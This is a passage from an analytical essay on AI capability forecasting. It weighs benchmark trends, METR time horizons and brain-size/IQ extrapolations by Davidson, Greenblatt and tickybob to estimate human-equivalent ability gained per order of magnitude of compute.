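The AlphaGo Zero run gives about 1,100 Elo points per doubling of compute, far above Davidson's range, but this probably overstates the return on compute. Engineers reduce the size of each adjustment late in training, which can improve performance sharply with little extra compute. The estimate also compares two points in one run, rather than two runs that each use the best model size for their amount of compute. Greenblatt noted that the final AlphaGo Zero, a bigger model, seems to have needed more compute to reach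 the same ratings, and that progress through the human range was slower than a rate of 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute would predict.

AlphaGo Zero also searches ahead during a game, and Greenblatt guessed that without the search the return might be closer to 1 SD per OOM. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much perfect practice as its computing budget allows. Few kinds of work have these features, so the Go figures are a better guide to what a model can gain under ideal training conditions than to AI progress in general.

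### Better algorithms count for more than bigger runs

Greenblatt counts OOMs of effective compute, which grows through better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that each year developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these raise effective compute twelvefold a year, or 1.1 OOMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain from algorithms higher, at about sixfold a year, which would raise effective compute 24-fold a year, or 1.4 OOMs.

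In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point the same day and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of progress to algorithms.

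A simple calculation supports them. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 for most of its 2026 Claude models is only five times as high, or 0.7 OOMs. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, those models would be less than 1 SD better than GPT-4, but the real difference is clearly much greater. However, a commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

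Effective compute is harder to measure because algorithms dominate its growth. To express a new method's advantage as a multiple of compute, a researcher has to estimate how much more compute the old method would need to match it. This takes only a modest extrapolation for GPT-4's exam scores, but nobody knows whether any amount of compute would let the methods of 2022 match a reasoning model that proves new theorems.

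An algorithm's measured efficiency gain can depend on the size of the training run used to test it. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Such a design might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only on small models would miss nearly all of the gain.

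### An estimate for 2026

Two kinds of measurement allow a rough update of Greenblatt's figure. The first comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, take to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

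*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise per year, so if effective compute grows 12- to 24-fold a year, each OOM of effective compute goes with a time horizon 5 to 8.5 times as long. These gains don't convert into human SDs, because METR estimates one human time for each task and not how widely people differ.

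The second measurement is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which can score a model that hasn't taken every test. Some people use the same method to defend IQ points as equal steps. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing by 1.4 and 1.1 OOMs a year gives 10 to 13 points per OOM of training compute.

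The index has no human scale, but the scores of o1 and o3 allow a crude conversion to human SDs. They scored 142.7 and 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points, and Greenblatt judged them about 1 SD apart. At 4.4 points per SD, a gain of 10 to 13 points per OOM equals 2.3 to 3.0 SDs per OOM, at least twice Greenblatt's figure.

This estimate deserves little weight. Given Epoch AI's margins of error for the two scores, the gap could be from about 2 to 6.5 points, which puts the result between 1.5 and 6 SDs per OOM. The link also depends on programming and mathematics contests, where reinforcement learning works best. If o3 was only half an SD better than o1 across a broader set of abilities, the central estimate falls to between 1.1 and 1.5.

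The calculation does reveal a problem with the step from o1 to o3, because 4.4 points on the index's trend correspond to two or three times the effective compute, not ten. Much of the difference may arise because OpenAI increased only the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold. If that was a small part of o1's total, the whole training run grew by much less. For example, if o1 spent 10% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, multiplying that part by ten would make the total only 1.9 times as large. Greenblatt's 1 SD per OOM for these models would then be a rate for reinforcement learning compute alone, and the rate for total training compute could be several times higher.

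### Why the conversion is fragile

SDs per OOM is constant only if a step on either scale means the same thing at every level. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has this property, whereas a degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Elo ratings come closest, but they measure only the ability to beat opponents at a game. The spacing of points on the Epoch index depends on modelling assumptions, as does the spacing of IQ points.

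Tests also stop measuring progress once models can answer the hardest questions, even though the models keep improving. On an exam where 1% of people get full marks, a model with a perfect score is at least 2.3 SDs above the mean, but a far better model would get the same score. Greenblatt warned that GPT-4 was already close to this ceiling on the verbal GRE. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the ceiling fifteen months later.

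METR had the same trouble with its earlier tasks and called any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Adding longer tasks helps, but paying experts to spend days on them is expensive. As of its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimated times for the rest.

Some of the recent speed-up may also come from a one-time change, the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. The rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of that to AI systems helping with the research. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread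 that began in 2024. Progress sped up about twofold just once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic, as we would expect if they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If that is right, the recent rate per OOM combines the lasting effect of more compute with a large one-time gain from a better training method.

The most serious difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven. People's abilities tend to correlate, which makes a single IQ score informative. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 SDs across just five academic exams. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people around two hours and never solved another third. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that models do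 worse when the goal is unclear or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success, which can come from checking that a program runs correctly but is usually unavailable for a promising research idea. A 2 SD gain on Codeforces therefore gives a forecaster little basis for predicting how much a model will improve at choosing what to research.

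## Forecasts: turning the brain-size correlation into a compute figure

The measured rate of AI progress depends on the test. An IQ score covers many mental abilities, so some forecasters have also tried to estimate the rate from human brains. They take the IQ gain that goes with a slightly larger brain, repeat it until the brain is many times larger, and convert brain size into training compute. Davidson, Greenblatt and tickybob have each published a calculation of this kind. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how to extend the human data.

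### Davidson's calculation

Davidson credits most of the reasoning behind his version, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. After a few hours reading research on brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might raise IQ by about 4.5 points. He then assumed that a brain's computing power rises in proportion to its volume, and that making an AI model 10% larger helps it as much as a 10% larger brain helps a person.

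Each 10% increase applies to a brain that has already grown, so it takes about 24 of them, not 90, to make a brain ten times larger:

number of steps = ln(10) ÷ ln(1.1) = 24.2

gain = 24.2 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

Davidson judged that a rise from IQ 45 to IQ 155 would cross the effective FLOP gap, raising the share of cognitive tasks a person can perform from less than 20% to nearly all. If crossing the gap takes a model ten times larger, it would require 100 times the training compute under compute-optimal scaling, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

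He also tried matching training compute to the computation a brain performs over a lifetime of learning. People with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation, and the gap would be 1 OOM. Measuring the gap from IQ 70 to IQ 125 halves either figure. Combining both assumptions gives the smallest estimate, 0.5 OOMs.

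The IQ range is a guess, since Davidson had no data on how much paid work people at each IQ could do. The slope has better support, but 4.5 points is at the top of the range that sibling and genetic studies suggest larger brains cause, which is 2.5 to 4.5. With the central estimate of 3.5 points, a tenfold larger brain adds only 85 points. Adding 110 would take a brain 20 times larger, which raises Davidson's compute gap from 2 OOMs to 2.6. With 2.5 points, the gap is 3.6 OOMs.

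### How he reached 4 OOMs

Davidson raised his best guess based on brain size to 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because AI abilities are uneven. To make his forecast, he considered this estimate alongside other evidence, giving each kind a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Davidson's best guess for the gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for different kinds of AI task | 5 | 4 |
| AI progress within one kind of task | 5 | 3 |
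| Length of the problems used in training | more than 5 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller gap | 4 |

Davidson based the estimate for different kinds of task partly on extrapolating language models' benchmark scores. On those trends, a model would master the first benchmark about 4 OOMs before the last. Davidson also compared GPT-1 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train.

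To estimate progress within one kind of task, he started from the step between GPT-2 and GPT-3, about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute, and guessed that two more such steps would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. The estimate based on problem length assumes that AI can learn some jobs from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting weeks or months for others.

The last row, by contrast, is a reason to expect a small gap. If a company cannot easily hand one step of a job to an AI system, AI may do little paid work until it can do nearly the whole job, so the 20% and 100% marks would be close together. Davidson also allowed for limits at both ends of the gap. He thought 2022's AI systems were well short of the 20% mark, and the total compute needed to match people at everything caps the gap.

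His final estimate was about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He reached it by judgement, but it's close to what his weights imply. If "more than 5" is counted as 5 and the human evidence as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical rows is 4.2. Removing the human evidence raises it to 4.6, and removing the animal evidence too raises it to 5.0, so the brain comparisons together lower the average by a little under 1 OOM.

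Later in 2023, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* rounded the slope to 5 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size, and the gain from a tenfold increase to 120 points. It also used the brain evidence as a loose upper limit on the compute gap, because a gap much larger than 5 orders of magnitude seemed hard to reconcile with how IQ changes with brain size.

The forecast depends heavily on the size of the gap. Davidson calculated that rising investment alone would take about 8 years to cross 4 OOMs but only 2 or 3 years to cross 2. Halving the gap cuts the time by more than half because developers can cover the first OOM quickly by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into one training run. When he also simulated AI speeding up research and allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median time was about 3 years.

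### Greenblatt's calculation

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt supposes that once AI systems match the best human researchers, they take over AI research and increase effective compute by 6 OOMs within a year. That would add 7.2 SDs at the 1.2 SDs per OOM he took from AI test results, or 18 or 36 SDs at the rates he calculated from brains.

He started with a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ and an SD of brain volume of 12%. A tenfold increase is then about 20 successive steps of 12%, and each step brings 0.3 SDs of IQ:

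SDs per tenfold size = r × ln(10) ÷ ln(1 + SD of volume) = 0.3 × 20.3 = 6.1

If training compute rises in proportion to brain size, this is also the gain per OOM of compute. If compute rises with the square of size, as under compute-optimal scaling, an OOM of compute makes the model only 3.2 times larger, and the gain halves to about 3 SDs. Davidson's 110 IQ points equal 7.3 SDs, so the two calculations agree fairly closely.

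Greenblatt considered whether the true rate is lower or higher. It could be lower because bigger brains may have more synapses per neuron, since each neuron has more others to connect to. He cited chimpanzees, which seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than people. If bigger brains do have more, a brain with 12% more volume might do 19% more computation, halfway between linear and quadratic growth. He put the result at 5 SDs per OOM, but repeating the calculation with steps of 19% gives about 4. Quadratic growth gives 3.

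A brain ten times larger uses ten times as much computation whenever it thinks, while an AI model trained with ten times the compute takes only about three times as much to run. Greenblatt thought this difference lowered the rate for a tenfold algorithmic improvement to 4 or 5 SDs. Ageing and harmful mutations could also make the figure too high, since both may shrink the brain and harm thinking in other ways. But AI might gain more from growth than brains do, because developers can increase a model's size and its data together, whereas people with larger brains get no extra experience.

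Greenblatt gave the brain comparison little weight. He expected automated research to continue the trend AI developers have already seen, at least at first, so past AI results seemed the better guide. He also expected returns to move closer to those of human brains once AI systems are far beyond human ability, but he gave no mechanism for that shift. The shift matters a good deal to his conclusion, because a forecaster who accepts it should expect progress per OOM to speed up.

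### tickybob's calculation

tickybob asked how much compute separates the median person from a world-historical genius. The calculation starts with the low end of the published estimates, that brain volume explains 5% of the variance in test scores. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.224, the square root of 0.05. If brain size had to produce all the variation in intelligence by itself, its spread would therefore have to be 1 ÷ 0.224, or 4.47 times, as wide as it is.

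tickybob took 17% as the SD of neuron count and multiplied it by 4.47 to get 76%. The most able of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above the median, so this imaginary genius has the following number of neurons, relative to the median person:

1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9

Giving a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, six times as many parameters raises its training compute about 36-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). tickybob called this a toy model and thought that, if it were right, AI would go from ordinary human ability to far beyond the best humans within a few years.

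This calculation adds the same number of neurons for each SD, 17% of the median person's count. Davidson and Greenblatt make each step a percentage of the already enlarged brain, so their steps grow. The imaginary genius is 29 SDs of neuron count above the median (6.5 × 4.47). Compounding 17% over 29 steps gives 96 times the median neuron count instead of 6 times, and about 9,200 times the compute, or nearly 4 OOMs.

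tickybob also combined the correlation for volume with the spread of neuron counts, which is wider. Volume varies by only 7.8% within each sex and tracks neuron count loosely, so the two don't belong in the same formula. The table gives the effect of both choices.

| SD of brain size | Size of genius's brain, steps added | Training compute (OOMs) | Size of genius's brain, steps compounded | Training compute (OOMs) |
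|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (tickybob's figure) | 5.9× | 1.5 | 96× | 4.0 |
| 10% (tickybob's low figure) | 3.9× | 1.2 | 16× | 2.4 |
| 7.8% (brain volume within one sex) | 3.3× | 1.0 | 8.9× | 1.9 |

tickybob wrote that the conclusion isn't sensitive to the share of variance explained. That is true only if the steps are added. Using 15% of variance instead of 5% lowers the estimate slightly in that case, from 1.5 to 1.2 OOMs, but lowers the compounded one from 4.0 to 2.3.

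### Adding steps or compounding them

The two methods give measurably different predictions only outside the human range. Suppose each extra 1% of brain volume adds half an IQ point for an average brain. For a brain 20% above average, adding half a point for each 1% predicts a gain of 10 points, while compounding the 1% increases predicts 9.1. Nave and colleagues' UK Biobank sample of 13,608 would include only about 70 people with brains that large for their sex. Their average IQ would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, far too large to detect a difference of 0.9. For a brain ten times the average, the predicted gains are 450 and 115 points.

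Adding steps gives impossible results below the median. With an SD of 76%, a person 1.3 SDs below the median (an IQ of about 80) would have no neurons, and nearly a tenth of the population would have a negative number. Compounding gives the same person 40% of the median count. That is a reason to prefer compounding, but it doesn't show how quickly ability grows above the human range.

niplav, a reader of tickybob's post, contrasted two ways brain features such as myelin, synapses and volume could combine. If they multiply, a serious shortfall in one severely limits ability, and most people cluster near the bottom, with a long tail of very able people. If they add, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, and ability follows a bell curve. tickybob replied that test scores do follow a bell curve, which favours the additive model. Mo Putera, another reader, pointed out that this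 is not evidence for it, because test publishers convert the scores to a bell curve.

tickybob also noted that intelligence depends on many genes with small effects, which fits the additive picture. But niplav suspected that this might hold only for the logarithm of ability. If IQ rises with the logarithm of a product of features, each doubling of brain size adds the same number of IQ points, which is the compounding method. The genetic evidence therefore does not settle the matter either.

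### How the result depends on the correlation

The formula Greenblatt used is easy to rerun with other inputs. The table shows the gain in human SDs from ten times the brain size and from ten times the training compute. Under compute-optimal scaling, the gain from compute is half the gain from brain size.

| Correlation (r) | Ten times the size, SD of 12% | Ten times the compute, SD of 12% | Ten times the size, SD of 7.8% | Ten times the compute, SD of 7.8% |
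|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 (2022 meta-analysis) | 4.9 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.19 (UK Biobank, one short test) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.12 (if half of 0.24 is causal) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Greenblatt's figure of 12% for the spread of brain volume is larger than the measured spread, even for men and women together. A smaller spread makes the slope steeper, so correcting this raises his estimate. His correlation of 0.3 is too high for a causal effect, and correcting that lowers the estimate, so the two errors nearly cancel. The central causal estimate of 3.5 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size gives 5.6 SDs for ten times the size and 2.8 SDs for ten times the compute, close to his estimates of 6 and 3.

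The lowest figure in the table for ten times the compute, 1.2, happens to equal the rate Greenblatt took from AI exam results. The two aren't fully comparable, because his figure also allows for spending part of each OOM on running more copies at higher speed. Most figures in the table are higher, so if the conversion is sound, human brains seem to gain more from extra size than AI systems have gained from an equivalent amount of compute.

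### Extending the line 20 SDs

A brain ten times the average volume would fill nearly 12 litres. It would be about 20 SDs above the mean on Greenblatt's figures and about 31 using the spread within one sex, while no healthy adult is more than a few SDs from the mean. A small bend in the relationship would go unnoticed in people but still change the answer a great deal. If each 10% step in volume added 5% less than the one before, starting from Davidson's 4.5 points, the 24 steps to a tenfold volume would add 64 points instead of 110. Between people with brains 15% below average and those 15% above, the slope would fall by only about 15%, probably too little for even the largest scanning studies to detect.

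One defence of the method is that it need not start from an average brain. Davidson's range from IQ 45 to 155 could run from a brain about 3.2 times smaller than average to one 3.2 times larger. The smaller brain would be roughly 370 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's, so only the upper half of the range goes beyond living primates. The loss of AI models also follows smooth curves across many orders of magnitude, so steady returns over such a range are at least possible.

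Neither reply shows that the human slope stays constant. The curves for AI models come from experiments in which developers increased training data along with model size. Davidson himself described going from a 10% difference to a tenfold one as extrapolating "heroically". A forecaster can reasonably use this extrapolation to choose between effective FLOP gaps of 2 and 10 orders of magnitude, but not between 2 and 3.

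### IQ as a ranking

IQ scores are built from ranks, so 110 points need not be a fixed amount of ability. Only about one person in 8,000 scores below 45, and about one in 8,000 scores above 155. The best evidence that IQ points are roughly equal steps in ability covers scores from 70 to about 145, which leaves out about a third of Davidson's range.

The problem is smaller for Davidson than it looks, because he uses the two scores only to identify people who can do certain shares of paid work. If he is right about those shares, another scale would give the same people different scores without changing how much larger one group's brains would have to be. Using scores of 70 to 125 keeps the calculation within the well-measured range, but it requires assuming that someone at 125 could do nearly every cognitive job as well as a professional, which is doubtful for the hardest work.

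The ranking matters more for Greenblatt because his AI systems end up about 6 SDs above the best human. He expected human variation to stop about 7 to 9 SDs above the median, but argued that whatever makes some people more able follows a normal curve, and that AI can extend that curve further than human biology can.

Greenblatt also warned that extra ability may bring smaller practical gains beyond the human range. He saw no such slowdown within the human range in AI research, where the best researchers at a company achieve far more than the median one. He measured AI gains in SDs of the general population but applied them as SDs within single professions. He called this messy but thought other errors were larger.

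### Volume as a stand-in for compute

Volume is an imperfect measure of how much a brain computes. To support treating the two as proportional, Davidson cited primates, whose neuron and synapse counts rise roughly in proportion to brain size across species. For people, he calculated an adjustment in the opposite direction to Greenblatt's, using the Danish neuron counts, in which brains 85% larger had only 61% more neurons. If each neuron does the same amount of computation, a 10% gain in computing power would require a 13% larger brain and add 5.8 IQ points, which would reduce the 2 OOMs to about 1.6. Davidson left this adjustment out to be cautious.

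If computation rises with volume to the power e, the two adjustments fit one formula:

SDs per tenfold computation = SDs per tenfold volume ÷ e

A starting value of 6.1 SDs gives 7.9 with an exponent of 0.77, 4.1 with 1.5 and 3.0 with 2. Nobody knows the human exponent well, so the result is uncertain by at least a factor of 2.5.

The calculation uses only the ratio between a large brain and a small one, so it does not depend on how many operations per second a brain performs, which estimates disagree on enormously. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work thought that an artificial network might match the brain with 1% as many connections. The calculation would still hold if that were true.

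Turning the brain-size correlation into a compute figure assumes that increasing parameters by a given ratio brings the same return as increasing brain tissue by that ratio. Sibling studies remove some of the other differences between people with larger and smaller brains, but they cannot show that this assumption holds.

### Experience that does not grow with the brain

Most disagreement about the conversion concerns the factor of two between size and compute. The human slope describes the effect of a larger brain with the same experience. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* saw no reason to apply compute-optimal scaling within a species and thought the gap from the human data should be half as large, or 1 OOM.

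The reviewer accepted that something like it may happen between species. Animals with more cortical neurons take longer to learn that a hidden object still exists. Cats, with 250 million, learn this at about 2 weeks, and humans, with 16.3 billion, at about 8 months. The reviewer took this as evidence that learning time rises in proportion to neuron number, but the figures suggest a slower rise, since humans have 65 times as many neurons as cats and take about 17 times as long.

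We can test the objection with the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to language models, which has one term for parameters and another for data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the brain about 10^14 synapses and 10^9 data points, one a second for 30 years. Treating synapses as parameters, the formula gives a loss of 0.008 from limited parameters and 1.17 from limited data. Making the brain ten times larger would reduce the first to 0.004 and leave the second unchanged, so the total loss would barely change.

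If brains learned like language models, people with larger brains would therefore score no higher on intelligence tests. They do score higher on average, so either a second of human experience holds far more than one token's worth of information or brains use their data very differently from language models. In both cases, the formula that turns 10 times the size into 100 times the compute does not describe human brains, even though the slope relating size to scores was measured in them.

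Davidson's choice of 2 OOMs can still be defended for AI, because a developer who makes a model ten times larger will normally also train it on ten times as much data, and both increase the compute required. But as Greenblatt noted, the extra data should bring gains that the human slope leaves out, so 110 points should take less than 2 OOMs. We can't estimate how much less from human data, so a range of 1 to 2 OOMs reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone, before any correction for the causal slope.

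### One score for uneven abilities

Davidson pointed out that a person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet calculators do it easily. He illustrated this unevenness with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape and AI ability as a rising flood. The height of the land shows how hard each task is for a machine, and the effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to all of it.

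The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* drew a stronger conclusion from the same picture. IQ is a reasonable measure of how demanding a task is for people, but equally demanding tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Automation has to cover both kinds of variation. If demands on human intelligence spread tasks over 2 orders of magnitude, and AI's particular weaknesses independently spread them over another 3, the easiest and hardest tasks could be 5 orders of magnitude apart.

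The brain-size figure would then be only a lower limit on the gap, and the true gap could be much larger. Davidson's table in effect averages this figure with the other evidence. The reviewer objected to that and thought Davidson should instead take roughly the largest of the lower limits, which would give at least 5 OOMs on Davidson's numbers.

The reviewer is right that a lower limit should not pull an estimate down. But taking the largest of several rough guesses also causes errors, because the largest is often too high by chance. The brain figure is also not a secure lower limit. If a person with an IQ of 45 can do much less than 20% of paid cognitive work, the 110 points cover more than the gap being estimated, and the figure could be too high. Davidson's own correction, from about 1 OOM to 2 or 3, is not based on a calculation. The brain evidence therefore gives him little reason to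 move from 5 OOMs to 4, though the difficulty of automating part of a job might give him one.

Greenblatt expected AI systems that match the best experts in a profession to already be far better than them at some parts of the work. So an average gain of several SDs could consist of enormous gains on those parts and small gains on the parts that limit overall performance.

### Whether newer forecasts still use brains

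Forecasts published since mid-2025 mostly base their rates of progress on AI systems. Forethought's 2025 paper uses the brain to estimate how much further AI software could improve after AI has automated AI research. It compares an AI system trained with 10^28 operations to a human, whose lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24. The comparison suggests that software could improve by about 4 orders of magnitude, with a range of 2 to 6, before AI learns as efficiently as people do.

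Efficiency might improve by another 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning, and part of that estimate comes from differences between people. The Forethought researchers suggest that combining the best human mutations, and adding more of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points, which they count as a 3- to 10-fold gain in efficiency. Davidson's 2023 method, applied to lifetime learning, gives nearly the same exchange rate, with 110 points for a tenfold increase. The gain from these mutations contributes at most 1 OOM to a total range of 6 to 16, so even a large error in it would barely change the forecast.

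The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, stopped using brains to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to match people. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons for coding tasks, because the group considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The model still measures AI against differences in human ability. For example, it defines superintelligence, without using any brain measurement, as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

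The group thinks the older method, matching computers to the brain's operations per second, has done surprisingly well. Around 2000, forecasters using it predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 with his preferred settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating the model for that moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This supports the general approach of counting compute, but it doesn't test the brain-size slope, which affects how long the last stretch takes more than when it begins.

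Forecasts based on benchmark trends can also be sensitive to a single assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model for depending heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this assumption can move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The METR model relies more on direct estimates of uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it. The disagreement is about which measurement of AI to trust, and neither side uses brain-size data to settle it.

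## Explanations of the differences that brain size leaves unexplained

Forecasts that convert brain size into compute use only a small part of what makes people differ. At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume explains 0.24², or about 6%, of the variance in test scores. The SD of IQ among people with brains of the same size is then:

15 × √(1 − 0.24²) = 14.6 points

Two random people differ by 16.9 IQ points on average. Two random people with brains of exactly the same size differ by 16.4.

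We can express these remaining differences in units of brain size. Sibling and genetic studies give a causal estimate of 3.5 IQ points per 10% of brain volume. At that rate, a gain of 14.6 points, which is one SD among people with the same brain size, would take a brain 1.5 times as large. Under compute-optimal scaling, a model 1.5 times as large takes 2.2 times the compute. For someone three SDs above the average for their brain size, the equivalent is a brain 3.3 times as large, or 11 times the compute. These figures are rough because they extrapolate the human slope well beyond the normal range of brain sizes.

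In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Millidge suggested four reasons why such similar brains perform so differently. Small reductions in error might unlock many tasks, human differences might be smaller than they look, harmful mutations might degrade some brains more than others, or some people might have better wiring. Millidge favoured a mixture of unlocked tasks and mutations, and thought the differences were also a little smaller than they look.

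### Small reductions in error

Nobody can observe a person's underlying prediction error, only their performance on tasks. Suppose error falls with the logarithm of brain size, while the number of tasks a brain can do rises exponentially as error falls:

error = c − a × ln(size)

tasks = constant × e^(−b × error)

Substituting the first line into the second makes the number of tasks proportional to size^(a × b). If a × b equals 1, the two effects cancel, and a 10% larger brain can do 10% more tasks. Millidge thought something like this must happen but gave no reason for an exact cancellation. One reader of the post went further and argued that nearly all intelligent behaviour emerges in the last small reductions in error. The reader cited *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on how GPT-3 gained new abilities from size alone.

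This account fits the AI evidence, since GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on exams after a small fall in loss. It could also explain why a slightly larger brain goes with a noticeably higher score, but it cannot explain why people whose brains are the same size score differently. If size were the only thing that lowered error, brain volume would predict test scores almost perfectly. Something else must lower error in some people, and the exponential would magnify its effect too.

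For AI, this implies that extra compute brings more useful ability than the scaling laws suggest. Millidge's later essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that this holds for all kinds of ability. A scaling law describes error on one body of text. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums long before it learns much advanced mathematics, so at large scale a further fall in error may barely improve its mathematics. The number of useful tasks a model gains with a given fall in error therefore depends on its training data.

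### Whether human differences are small

IQ tests mostly use questions that some people can answer and others can't, because questions that everyone or no one can answer don't distinguish between people. This could make a narrow range of ability look wide. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that human brains are much more alike than different, and that all people occupy a small area in the space of possible minds. If so, an AI system that caught up with the least able people should overtake the most able soon afterwards.

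AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this prediction with the history of games. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. On the quiz show Jeopardy, programs took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, but nobody measured how long they took to reach the weaker champions' level.

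Those decades are weaker evidence about today's AI than they seem, because developers now add compute much faster. Davidson estimated that crossing the human range in Go takes 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs of training compute. A developer who increases compute fourfold a year would cover that in two to five years.

Some evidence also suggests that the human range is wide in absolute terms. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Training and persistence probably account for part of these gaps.

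Even if human differences in intelligence are tiny on some universal scale, brain size would still explain only 6% of the variation, because shrinking every difference by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. A universal scale would weaken Millidge's puzzle about how large the differences are, but it would not explain where they come from.

### Harmful mutations

Every child has some new mutations that neither parent carried. A few do slight harm, and natural selection removes them slowly, because carriers leave slightly fewer descendants. The number in the population settles where removals match arrivals:

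average number carried = new harmful mutations per person ÷ proportional loss of offspring from each

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has two new harmful mutations and each mutation reduces the expected number of children by 1%. A mutation then lasts about 100 generations, and the average person carries 200. Chance makes this number vary from person to person with an SD of about √200, or 14. If each mutation lowered IQ by one point, these differences alone would produce nearly the whole spread of IQ.

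They would also produce a bell curve. The total of many small, independent effects follows one closely, because an extreme total requires a great many of them to push in the same direction. The same is true of any trait that depends on thousands of genetic variants, harmful or not.

In this example, a person with no harmful mutations would have an IQ 200 points above average. That number shouldn't be taken literally, but it illustrates Millidge's point that even the most capable people may fall far short of what a human-sized brain could do. If so, an AI system that matched the brain's size and design would be much more capable than any person, and forecasts that call this amount of compute "human-level" would be too cautious.

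Little of the effect of IQ-linked variants seems to pass through brain size, which is consistent with mutation load but also with other explanations. Genome-wide studies mainly detect common variants, while new harmful mutations are rare. A common variant that slightly impairs the brain may persist because, for example, it protects against an infection or selection for intelligence has been too weak to remove it.

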